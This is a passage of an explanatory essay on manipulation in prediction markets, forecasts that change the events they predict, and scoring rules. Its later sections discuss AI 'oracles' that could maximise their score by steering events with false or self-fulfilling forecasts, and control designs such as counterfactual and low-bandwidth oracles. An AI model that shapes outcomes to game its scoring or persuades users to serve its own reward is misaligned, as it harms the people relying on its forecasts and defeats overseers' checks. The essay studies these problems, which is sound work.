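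This hurts honest traders, because the price also ends at 66% when they have real evidence for 80% or 90%. The final probability still averages 50% across all cases, just as the average target has no effect in Hanson and Oprea's model. But accuracy falls, because each trader's evidence is fixed and a manipulator's losses can't pay anyone to gather more.

Huang and Shoham propose a remedy for the case where the honest traders suspect nothing. They would let traders take many turns but limit how far each can move the probability in one turn. An honest trader who moves it by less than the limit has reached the probability she believes, so the others can work out her evidence. A manipulator imitating extreme evidence usually has to keep moving the probability for longer. They would therefore stop the market once all but one of the traders have made a move smaller than the limit, and publish the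 probability at that point.

In the simulations with two traders, small limits reduced the error to as little as a tenth of what it would have been had trading continued. With a small enough limit, the manipulator usually had more than an 80% chance of being the last to reveal his supposed evidence, compared with 50% without limits.

Limits slow the market. The number of rounds rose exponentially as the limit shrank, though the most accurate limits often needed fewer than ten rounds. If the limit is too small, the honest trader may use all of it and reveal nothing while the manipulator keeps pushing the price. The method works poorly when honest traders often have strong evidence, because they then look like manipulators. It also depends on honest traders thinking only about the current turn, and on counting traders correctly. A manipulator with two accounts could end trading by letting one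 finish early, while the false signal from the other still affected the price.

### What happened in laboratory markets

Manipulation is hard to study outside the laboratory because manipulators usually hide what they are doing, and nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Experimenters can choose the true value, divide the evidence among the traders and pay some of them to manipulate, but their experiments have produced conflicting results.

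In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median price at which a single asset traded. These traders offered more for the asset, but prices were no less accurate, because the other traders changed the offers they were willing to accept. The experiment supports the claim that traders can correct for a bias they expect. But even without manipulators, the market had not fully combined the traders' information, so manipulation had less accuracy to reduce.

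In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran an experimental market with observers who did not trade but had to forecast the asset's value from its price. Without manipulators, prices improved the observers' forecasts, even though those prices reflected only part of the traders' information. The experimenters then gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. These traders tried to manipulate prices, but the experimenters found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. This does not show that manipulation had no effect, especially since an imperfect market gives noisy forecasts anyway.

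Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, reached the opposite result with well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to mislead the people forecasting from the market. Prices were imperfect but useful until manipulators were added, and then they carried no information. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than guessing because their forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction from the truth. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, so forecasters who looked at the outstanding offers to buy and sell might have been harder to mislead.

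Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, started with a market that worked well. Each session had eight traders and four "managers", who watched the prices and then voted on what to do. One of three states was true, and each state had a contract that paid 10 units if that state was true. The experimenters told half the traders that one of the false states was false, and told the other half that the other one was. The traders could therefore identify the true state only by combining their information. They had two minutes to trade.

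Each manager earned 400 units if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose either of the other two, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. In about half the rounds, two traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false. Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, it had the highest price in 75% of markets when everyone knew they were present, and in 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present.

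The other traders could not correct these prices because too few of them could tell which purchases were false. Two honest traders had the same information as the two manipulators. Once early trading had ruled out the third state, the honest pair knew the answer and bought the true contract, while the manipulators bought the false one. The other four traders could not tell the two pairs apart. Traders also had limited cash, could not sell contracts they did not own, and could offer to buy or sell only one of each contract at a time. Counting base pay, trading and the managers' decision, the manipulators received an average of 605 units a round when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others were unsure. They would have received 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

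### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most clearly in how predictable the manipulators were. In the 2006 experiment, the other traders knew that some people wanted a high price, so they could allow for it, much as Hanson and Oprea's dealers subtract the expected orders. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, the state the manipulators wanted to promote changed from round to round. Telling the other traders that manipulators were present helped them a little, but they still did not know which contract to distrust.

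The manipulators' motives and money also mattered. A trader whose bonus depends partly on the price still loses money by overpaying, and may stop when the losses grow. The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' study cared only about misleading forecasters and could afford to continue, so they were more like the oil company Yglesias had in mind.

The harm from manipulation can also be harder to see in a market that already worked badly. This may explain part of the difference between the 2006 experiment's result and that of Choo and colleagues, but it does not explain the result of Deck and colleagues, whose market also worked imperfectly at the start. None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

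The experiments also leave out the mechanism behind Hanson's strongest claim. Experimenters usually give traders their information for free and do not let them buy more, so a manipulator's losses cannot pay for research. The results show that other traders can cancel an expected bias but don't always do so. They don't show whether manipulators would make prices more accurate if traders had weeks to investigate.

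### When people distrust an accurate price

Choo and colleagues also measured the effect of suspicion alone. In half of their sessions, the managers did not know whether manipulators were present in a given round. The table shows how often the highest price identified the true state and how the managers voted.

| Situation | True state had the highest price | Voted with the highest price | Voted for the status quo | Voted for another policy |
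|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% | 2% | 8% |
| No manipulators, but managers were unsure | 95% | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Manipulators, but managers were unsure | 68% | 58% | 21% | 21% |

When there were no manipulators, suspicion made managers less willing to follow the highest price, even though that price was no less reliable. Always voting with it would have earned them an average of 374 units a round. Their actual votes earned 237, so distrust cost them 37% of what they could have earned.

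Following the market was usually sensible even with manipulators present. The status quo pays 100 units, and a manager who votes with the highest price can expect more than that if the price is right more than 62.5% of the time. She can expect 200 units if it is right 75% of the time and 144 if it is right 68% of the time. The managers earned less than 100 from their votes. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo, whereas many voted for a policy that the market ranked lower.

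The managers had some reason to be wary, since in five of the fourteen sessions the status quo would have earned more than following the market in rounds with manipulators. A large gap between the prices was a useful guide, as the highest price was right in 25 of the 28 markets with manipulators where it was at least four times the next one. Managers who were unsure followed the market less often when manipulators really were present, which suggests that they noticed something in the trading.

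Choo and colleagues describe an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) that found a similar mismatch between trust and accuracy. The experiment compared markets to discussion groups when some participants had a reason to manipulate. The markets combined information better, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who may trade, and telling decision makers about the restriction, to reduce manipulation and increase trust. This conflicts with Hanson's argument, which depends on almost anyone being free to enter the market and win the manipulators' money. A restriction that kept out a manipulator might also keep out the people most likely to correct the false price.

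## When a forecast cannot avoid changing the probability

Traders can correct a false price only if something other than the price determines what the contract is worth. In the last section, its worth depended on the bank's accounts, which justified a 30% chance of closure whatever the market showed. If depositors instead respond to the price as in the bank-run curve introduced earlier, and a run would close the bank, a price of 30 cents gives a 25% chance of closure and a price of 40 cents gives 35.5%. If the price stays at 40 cents, a trader who sells there can expect to gain 4.5 cents per contract instead of 10, because the false price has itself made closure more likely.

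Some writers hold that a forecast is not at fault merely for influencing the event. Anyone who publishes a number to people who can act on it may change the event, so a rule against influence would silence an engineer who warns about a dam as well as someone spreading rumours. These writers ask that an honest public forecast be correct after publication, which means it must be a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues defend this standard on practical grounds. A reader who sees 30% learns something useful about the bank, and can plan around it, only if the published number is always close to the resulting chance, whatever part the number played in bringing that chance about.

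### Why a correct forecast usually exists

Social scientists once worried that such a forecast might not exist. If a forecaster adjusts her forecast to allow for her readers' reaction, the readers then react to the new forecast, and the corrections may never end. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered this worry in *The Predictability of Social Events* with a model of a commodity market in which the price depends on what suppliers expect and suppliers listen to forecasts.

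In a simple example with invented numbers, wheat will sell for 9 dollars a bushel minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers plant more when they expect a high price. If nobody publishes a forecast, farmers will expect last year's price of 4 dollars, and the price will be 7. An economist can predict this correctly in private, but if she publishes 7 dollars and the farmers believe her, they will plant more and the price will be 5.50. If she publishes 5.50 instead, the price will be 6.25. The correct public prediction is 6 dollars, which she can find by solving one equation before publishing anything.

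On a graph of an event's resulting probability against the published forecast, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The response curve is on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0%, because a probability cannot be negative, and on or below it at 100%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast will be correct once published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

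Herbert Simon applied the theorem to election polls in the same year. A poll may lead some voters to back the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) and others to back the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Simon argued that if the candidate's actual share varies continuously with the published share, a pollster who knows how voters react can publish a figure that comes true.

These results are conditional. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani as concluding only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is possible. In their view, the hard part of forecasting society is the ordinary problem of knowing how it works.

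Palacio-Vera (2023) thinks, in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, that this understates what the forecaster must know, because the correct forecast also depends on how many people will believe it. In the wheat example, if half the farmers ignore the economist and still expect 4 dollars, her forecast of 6 dollars produces a price of 6.50, and the correct forecast is 6.40. A correct forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster can find it.

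### When the response jumps

A correct forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist if the response is discontinuous. Suppose a regulator will lend a bank money if the published chance of a run reaches 50%. The chance of a run is 70% without the loan and 20% with it. Any forecast of 50% or more triggers the loan and lowers the chance to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 70%, so no forecast is correct. A forecast just under 50% has the smallest error, about 20 points.

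A more gradual rule makes a correct forecast possible again. If the probability of a loan rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to 100% at a forecast of 55%, a forecast of about 49% is correct. But the forecast has to be very precise, because in that range each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the chance of a run by five percentage points.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon's own case was of the discontinuous kind. Votes are whole numbers, so a vote share cannot take every value between 0 and 1, and Aubert thought Simon was wrong to treat it as continuous. He also thought that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was redundant because people had already forecast elections correctly. Simon published a reply that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*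 (1997). Barrow made the same objection in 1998, when he answered a reviewer of his book *Impossibility* by writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

The objection that votes come in whole numbers is correct as a point about the theorem, but it matters little for forecasts of large elections. Suppose 100,000 people vote, and raising the published figure by one vote changes the result by at most nine votes. Then some forecast must come within five votes of the result, an error of 0.005 percentage points. The lack of intermediate values matters much more if the forecast only names a winner. When enough voters want to prove the pollster wrong, candidate A loses if the pollster names A and wins if he names B, so both possible forecasts are wrong and no other forecast is approximately right.

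Aubert's complaint about mathematics and society is harder to judge. It is a mathematical claim that a correct forecast exists if voters react in a certain way, but whether they do react that way is a factual question. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a related criticism, that Simon's proof relies on assumptions about society rather than on the mathematics. It also objects to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a marginal irregularity. One reason to share this concern is that a response function can change. Voters who learn that a pollster has adjusted his figures for their reaction may react to the adjustment too. A defender of Simon's proof can include that reaction in a new response function, but then has to know a good deal more about the voters.

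Later papers reach different conclusions about whether forecasts that affect events can be accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's research with a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. It draws on outcome indistinguishability, which judges forecasts by whether statistical tests can distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones.

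A test of that kind can be easier to pass than one requiring each forecast to be a fixed point. For example, the forecaster facing the regulator's 50% rule could publish 49% for 59 similar banks and 50% for another 41. About 49 or 50 of the 100 banks would suffer runs, so the forecasts would be right on average. But checking the two groups separately would show runs at 70% of the first and 20% of the second.

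### One correct forecast or several

A correct forecast is most useful if it is the only one. It is sure to be the only one if the slope of the response function is always below 1 in size, which means that changing the forecast by one point always changes the chance by less than a point. If 20% and 50% were both correct, raising the forecast from 20% to 50% would raise the chance by exactly 30 points, so the slope would be at least 1 somewhere between them. The same condition makes the fixed point stable, so a forecaster who keeps replacing her forecast with the chance it produces gets closer to the correct forecast each time. If the slope never exceeds a half in size, each replacement at least halves her error.

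Election polls may well meet the condition. A review of research that Rochberg cites found no evidence that polls and early returns had a large net effect on results, although small effects were possible. Responses become steeper when people react to each other as well as to the forecast. Rochberg imagines a president who predicts a sharp fall in share prices. A fraction *x* of investors believe him and sell, the same fraction of those believers also allow for the selling that his statement will cause, and so on. If every level of reasoning adds equally to sales, the total is proportional to

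$$x + x^2 + x^3 + \cdots = \frac{x}{1-x}$$

In this model, raising *x* from 50% to 80% quadruples the selling. The model is crude, since it lets people sell the same shares more than once, but it shows how a modest gain in credibility can have a large effect.

Whether a public forecast can be correct also depends on the direction in which people react. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors who join a run are trackers. In his model, which lets people revise their expectations after mistakes, a group with many hermits has a stable equilibrium. A public forecast can then be correct if a private one can, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public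 forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the depositors behave like trackers. Differentiating the response function gives its slope at each of the three correct forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Slope there | Chance of a run if the forecast is one point higher |
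|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 10.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.225 | 61.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64 | 90.6% |

Re-forecasting reduces a small error near 10% and 90%, where the slope is below 1, and increases it near 60%, where the slope is above 1. A newspaper that starts at 59% and keeps publishing the chance that its last forecast produced will be at 48% after twelve revisions and 10% after twenty-four. If it starts at 61%, it will be at 70% after twelve and 89% after twenty-four. These figures assume that depositors respond to every revision as they did to the first, and that no run happens in the meantime. A newspaper that knows the curve could do the same calculation privately and publish only the last number.

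The newspaper cannot use accuracy to choose which number to print, because all three are exactly right once published, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and another nearly ruins it. A forecaster rewarded by the quadratic score would prefer 100%, even though that forecast is not correct. The choice can depend on the starting point, as it does in the re-forecasting example, or the forecaster can make it herself or leave it to someone else.

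This also makes a good track record poor evidence for the theory behind a forecast. If an analyst thinks the bank is weak and publishes 90%, the event will happen about as often as she forecasts, and the same is true if she thinks the bank is sound and publishes 10%. By the 1970s, most philosophers of science had concluded that forecasts of this sort raise only minor problems of method. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) argues that this consensus was premature and came from too narrow an understanding of such predictions, which he instead describes in terms of probabilities.

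### Whether silence is neutral

A newspaper that does not want to choose might print nothing, but whether that avoids influence depends on what its readers expected. Rochberg gives the example of two basketball teams, A and B, with A the favourite by 8 points. Coaches usually predict victory, and players discount these predictions. If B's coach says his team will win by 5, his players may conclude they will probably lose by up to 5, which is close to what they already thought. But if he says nothing, they may think he expects a heavy defeat and would not admit how heavy, and conclude they will lose by 15 or 20. Rochberg suspects that many cheerful predictions do little more than prevent this, but he has no data on real teams.

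Withholding a forecast can also change the chance of a run on the bank. Suppose the newspaper prints its forecasts up to 50% and withholds higher ones to avoid causing alarm. Once depositors notice the pattern, they can infer that a missing forecast was above 50%. If they treat it as 70%, the chance of a run is 72%, just as if the newspaper had printed 70%. Readers learn nothing from silence only if they were not expecting a forecast, or if the decision to stay silent did not depend on what the forecast would have been. A newspaper that never publishes forecasts for individual banks meets this requirement.

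Publishing no forecast may still do harm. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% if a newspaper publishes nothing, but would be 10% if it published a forecast of 10%. By staying silent, the newspaper leaves the bank with 20 percentage points of avoidable risk. Whether that is wrong depends on how responsible people are for harm they merely fail to prevent, which no theory of forecasting can settle.

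Another way to avoid the choice is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that earlier work on AI systems that only make predictions mostly took this approach, asking for forecasts of hypothetical worlds that the prediction cannot affect. Such a forecast has one right answer, which is 30% in this example. But when the newspaper prints it, depositors who overlook the condition respond as they would to any other forecast of 30%, and the actual chance becomes 25%, even though 30% is still correct for the hypothetical case.

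### Beliefs that alter their own truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem in cases where holding a belief, without publishing it, changes the chance that it is true. Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) uses such cases to test the idea that a rational belief is the one expected to be most accurate.

In the Promotion case, Alice's insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she cannot hide what she thinks. If she believes to degree *x* that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*. Only a belief of 50% matches the chance it produces, so 50% is the only fixed point. But if Alice starts at 80% and keeps revising her belief to match her chance, she alternates between 20% and 80% and never reaches it. With a linear relation like this one, such revisions converge only when the slope of the chance with respect to the belief is smaller than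 1 in size, and here it is −1.

In the Leap case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree *x* that he will succeed, his chance of success is *x*, so every belief is a fixed point. But his expected squared-error penalty is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If he cares only about accuracy, he should be certain, but he can equally well be certain of crossing or of falling.

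In a third case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten children indoors will decide whether to come out by reading her mind. If she is sure that she sees the first child, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is sure that no child is there, they will all come. The honest beliefs have an expected penalty of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. Denying what she sees carries a penalty of 1, but lets her be certain and right about the other ten. Under a theory that simply minimises the total penalty, she should deny it, which hardly anyone would call rational.

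Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that this treats a belief as if it were an action. People act to make the world fit their aims, whereas a belief is supposed to fit the world. They distinguish evaluating a state of belief from evaluating the act of adopting it, and argue that rationality in belief concerns the state. In their view, a belief gets no credit for accuracy it gains by changing the facts, so Emily should keep believing that the child she sees is there. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar separation when they require a forecast to be the best report given the chance it produces, with that chance held fixed. Any forecast that meets this requirement under a strictly proper scoring rule is a fixed point.

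This reply explains why Alice should settle on 50%, but it leaves Bob free to believe anything. A philosopher may accept that, since Bob can have practical rather than evidential reasons to be confident. It is harder for a newspaper to accept, because publishing a forecast is an act as well as a statement of belief, and other people bear the consequences.

### Correct forecasts chosen for bad ends

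Suppose the editor holds contracts that pay if the bank closes. He knows the response curve and prints 90%. His forecast is correct, and if he did the same to 100 such banks, about 90 would fail, so nobody who checked his record would find an error. By the fixed-point standard he has been honest. But to win a bet, he has also made the chance of a run 90%, when the other stable forecast would have made it 10%. On the intent view this is event manipulation without a false statement, and on the harm view the damage is as great as if he had lied.

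The case shows that a forecast can be correct without being innocent. Defenders of the standard need not claim otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues say that fixed points are not all that matters, and that a forecaster with several available should ideally choose a good one. The standard then limits the editor to correct forecasts, and another rule has to govern his choice among them. He could be barred from holding a stake, or the newspaper could commit in advance to printing the lowest correct figure. Letting the starting point decide would keep the editor's motives out of the choice, but the forecast could still cause a run, since a newspaper that starts at 61% ends up near 90% even if nobody wants one.

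A kinder editor might instead print 0% to protect the bank. The chance of a run would then fall to about 8%, which is lower than any correct forecast can achieve. The standard forbids this, so the bank's risk stays two points higher than it could be. Rochberg discusses a similar temptation, a president who predicts the end of a recession in the hope of bringing it about. He warns that such a forecaster risks his reputation, and that people give less weight to predictions obviously made for their effect. The curve applies only if depositors take the editor's figures at face value. If they learn that he prints 0% for every bank, he will no longer be able to lower the risk by those two points, or to calm depositors with an honest 10%.

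If depositors are so nervous that 90% is the only forecast that would be correct once published, even a well-meaning editor can only print it, print a false forecast or print nothing, which depositors may take as bad news. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. For a bank, that may require changing how depositors respond to forecasts. Deposit insurance gives them less reason to run whatever the newspaper prints, and if it weakens their response enough, the high fixed point disappears.

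## Why scoring rules can reward changing the event

Suppose the editor sells his contracts on the bank's closure, and the newspaper's owner pays him only by the quadratic score. He still has a financial interest in what happens to the bank, because he earns more for forecasting near-certain events than doubtful ones. He therefore gains if his published forecast leads depositors to make the outcome more certain.

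On one view, a forecaster manipulates when he stands to gain by steering the event and acts on that incentive, whether his forecast is true or false. This view covers more than the fixed-point standard, which does not count a correct forecast as manipulation even if the forecaster chose it for the money. It also lets the owner check whether the payment rewards steering the event before anyone has lied. Oesterheld and colleagues lean this way, since they think it undesirable for a forecaster to have any incentive except honesty, even if the forecasts are roughly accurate. Like most of the other writers in this section, they are concerned with AI. Some researchers have proposed "oracle" AI systems, which only make predictions, as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals on their own, but an oracle that maximises its score is also pursuing a goal if its predictions can change the event.

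### A false forecast that pays best

The expected quadratic score is ‖*q*‖² − ‖*p* − *q*‖², where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the actual chance of the event. A rain forecaster can't change *q*, and so controls only the penalty for inaccuracy, ‖*p* − *q*‖². For the bank, *q* is *f*(*p*), so the editor also controls ‖*q*‖², which is larger when the outcome is more predictable.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Reward for predictability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected score |
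|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same. A forecast of 100% scores better than either, although it is false and makes a run more likely than any other forecast would. The owner might not notice the error, because if the editor printed 100% for 20 such banks, about 19 would suffer runs. Influencing the event to improve the score is not always harmful, since printing 0% protects the bank and scores better than an honest 10%. However, the editor would score better still by printing 100%, which makes a run most likely.

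A harsher rule makes little difference here. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who declares an outcome certain and is wrong, so the editor would not print 100%. He would get his best expected score by printing about 97%, which would make the chance of a run about 94%.

### How large the error can be

Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of someone who honestly reports *p*. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster raises her published forecast slightly, her expected score changes at the rate

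$$G''(p)\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr) + G'(p)\,f'(p)$$

The term with *G*″ pushes the forecaster towards accuracy and is zero when her forecast is correct. The term with *G*′ is her gain from making the event more predictable, and it is usually not zero even then. Suppose the editor moves from an honest 90% to 91%. The chance of a run rises to 90.6%, which adds 0.010 to his reward for predictability, while the penalty for inaccuracy is only 0.00003.

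Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions with a single correct forecast where some false forecast scores higher. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point, unless it is 0% or 100%. An honest forecast between those extremes would score highest only by coincidence, such as when the response is exactly flat at that forecast. For rain, the response is flat because forecasts don't physically affect the weather, so the theorem is no reason to distrust weather forecasters. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error.

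Setting the rate of change to zero does give the size, for any best-paid forecast strictly between 0% and 100%:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

Under the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is *f*′(*p*) times (*p* − ½). Suppose 70% is the only correct forecast, and each extra point in the forecast raises the event's chance by a quarter of a point. The forecast with the highest expected score is then 80%, which produces a chance of 72.5%. The forecaster raises her expected score from 0.58 to 0.59 by forecasting 80% instead of 70%, but her forecast is then wrong by 7.5 points.

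For any number of outcomes, the general limit is

$$\|p-f(p)\| \le \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the published probabilities and the probabilities that result from publishing them. *L<sub>f</sub>* measures the forecaster's influence, as the most that the resulting probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. *L<sub>G</sub>* is the fastest rate at which an honest forecaster's expected score changes with her beliefs, so it measures how strongly the rule rewards predictable events. *γ* is the smallest curvature of *G* and measures how sharply the rule punishes small errors.

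For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic rule, the limit on the error is half of *L<sub>f</sub>*. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the chance by at most a tenth of a point, the forecast with the highest expected score is wrong by at most 5 points. For the bank, *L<sub>f</sub>* is about 1.25, so the limit is 62 points, which is too loose to be useful when the actual error is 5.4 points.

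Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the highest-scoring forecasts for 948 randomly generated response functions with five outcomes. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases it was more than 0.138, or about 10 points. The error depended more on where the correct forecast lay than on how strong the influence was. Most real forecasts probably have much less influence than these random functions allowed, so the simulations show how far the incentive can push a forecast rather than how wrong forecasters usually are.

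### Choosing a different rule

According to the error formula, a sponsor can reduce the error for yes-or-no events by choosing a rule that makes *G*′/*G*″ small everywhere. If *G*(*p*) is *e<sup>Kp</sup>*, that ratio is 1/*K*, so a large enough *K* makes the error as small as the sponsor likes.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. If the slope of the response is at most a half, *K* has to be 50 to keep the error within one point. The rule then penalizes a small error about 4,000 times as heavily at a forecast of 67% as at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a sponsor can't realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other, and that an AI system trained with this rule might predict badly near 50%. They prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted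 error shrinks.

An exponential rule also favours one outcome. With *e<sup>Kp</sup>*, the editor earns most near the highest correct forecast, so he would still print a number near 90%. The owner could reverse the rule to *e*<sup>−*Kp*</sup>. With *K* at 50, the editor would then earn most by printing about 9%, and the chance of a run would be just under 10%. The forecast would be close to honest and the bank fairly safe. But the owner would have to know in advance which outcome to favour. If a different bank were insolvent and sure to fail whatever the newspaper printed, the reversed rule would pay the editor almost nothing for distinguishing a 90% chance from a 70% one.

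With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence. Splitting a three-candidate election into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help, because the sum of the three scores is itself a scoring rule for the three-way forecast.

### Fining forecasters who misreport

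The owner could instead keep an ordinary scoring rule and fine the forecaster for dishonesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies an event that has probability *p* before anyone publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast *p̂* moves the probability towards *p̂*, to *αp̂* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *α* measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. An audit may then catch a dishonest forecaster, and is more likely to do so the further *p̂* is from *p*.

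Suppose the forecaster pays the squared-error penalty, the audit catches her with probability (*p̂* − *p*)², and the fine is *c*. Chan's formula for the best-paid forecast then becomes

$$\hat p = p + \frac{\alpha\,(2p-1)}{2c+2-4\alpha}$$

as long as the result is between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. If *p* is 70% and *α* is a quarter, a forecaster who faces no fine reports 80%, as in the earlier example. A fine equal to the largest possible squared-error penalty brings her down to about 73%, and one ten times as large brings her to 70.5%. No fine brings her all the way to 70%, because the chance of being caught in a tiny lie is much smaller than the gain from it. Chan proves that the same is true for every strictly proper rule, unless *p* is 0%, 50% or 100%.

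Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a fixed salary, leaving the audit as the only incentive. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, and she risks a fine if she lies. But the auditor has to know *p* well enough to recognise a lie, and anyone who knew it that well would have little need for the forecaster. Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

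The audit can also punish an accurate forecast. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because polls make her victory look certain. If *p* is 90%, publishing 90% reduces the probability to 64%, and only a forecast of about 78% would be correct after publication. An auditor who compares forecasts with *p* would fine a forecaster for publishing 78%. Chan counts every report other than *p* as manipulation, but concedes that the question is less clear when a forecaster changes the probability whatever she reports.

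### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

A forecast that nobody reads cannot affect the event, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to design a "counterfactual" oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the mechanism, an "erasure event" that occasionally hides the answer from users.

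A newspaper's owner could do something similar by sealing one forecast in a hundred at random and paying the editor only for those. The editor doesn't know which forecasts will be sealed, so he has to write each one as if depositors will never see it. If the chance of a run is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, he does best to write 30%.

Publishing that figure still changes the actual chance, but this is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to prevent them. A counterfactual oracle can report that a dam has a 70% chance of failing if nobody hears the warning, without its score suffering when engineers repair the dam.

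The payments still depend on some warnings staying sealed, so occasionally a town would hear nothing about a dam that its newspaper believed was about to fail. The owner also learns about the editor's accuracy from only one forecast in a hundred, and depositors may react when a forecast they expected is missing. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasure events happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answers. Nobody then has to withhold a real warning, but the answer is only as good as the model's prediction of what would happen if that answer were erased.

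Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can give only a limited amount of information. This makes it harder for a system to talk its users into something with a long answer. It would do little to protect the bank, because the choice between printing 10% and printing 90% is enough to determine whether the bank fails.

### Paying for accuracy alone

Another way to remove the influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a Covid forecast where officials impose social distancing if the published chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. As with the regulator's loan to the bank, no single forecast is correct. But forecasts of 100% without distancing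 and 0% with it are correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which factors affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions account for every route from the forecast to the event.

A correct forecast may exist without earning the highest score. Even when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the event, ordinary scoring rules generally fail, because the forecaster can still influence which condition comes about and may prefer the more predictable one. Boeken and colleagues offer one solution, which is scoring a forecast only on its distance from the probability it produces. In the bank's case, this would keep the penalty for inaccuracy and remove the reward for predictability.

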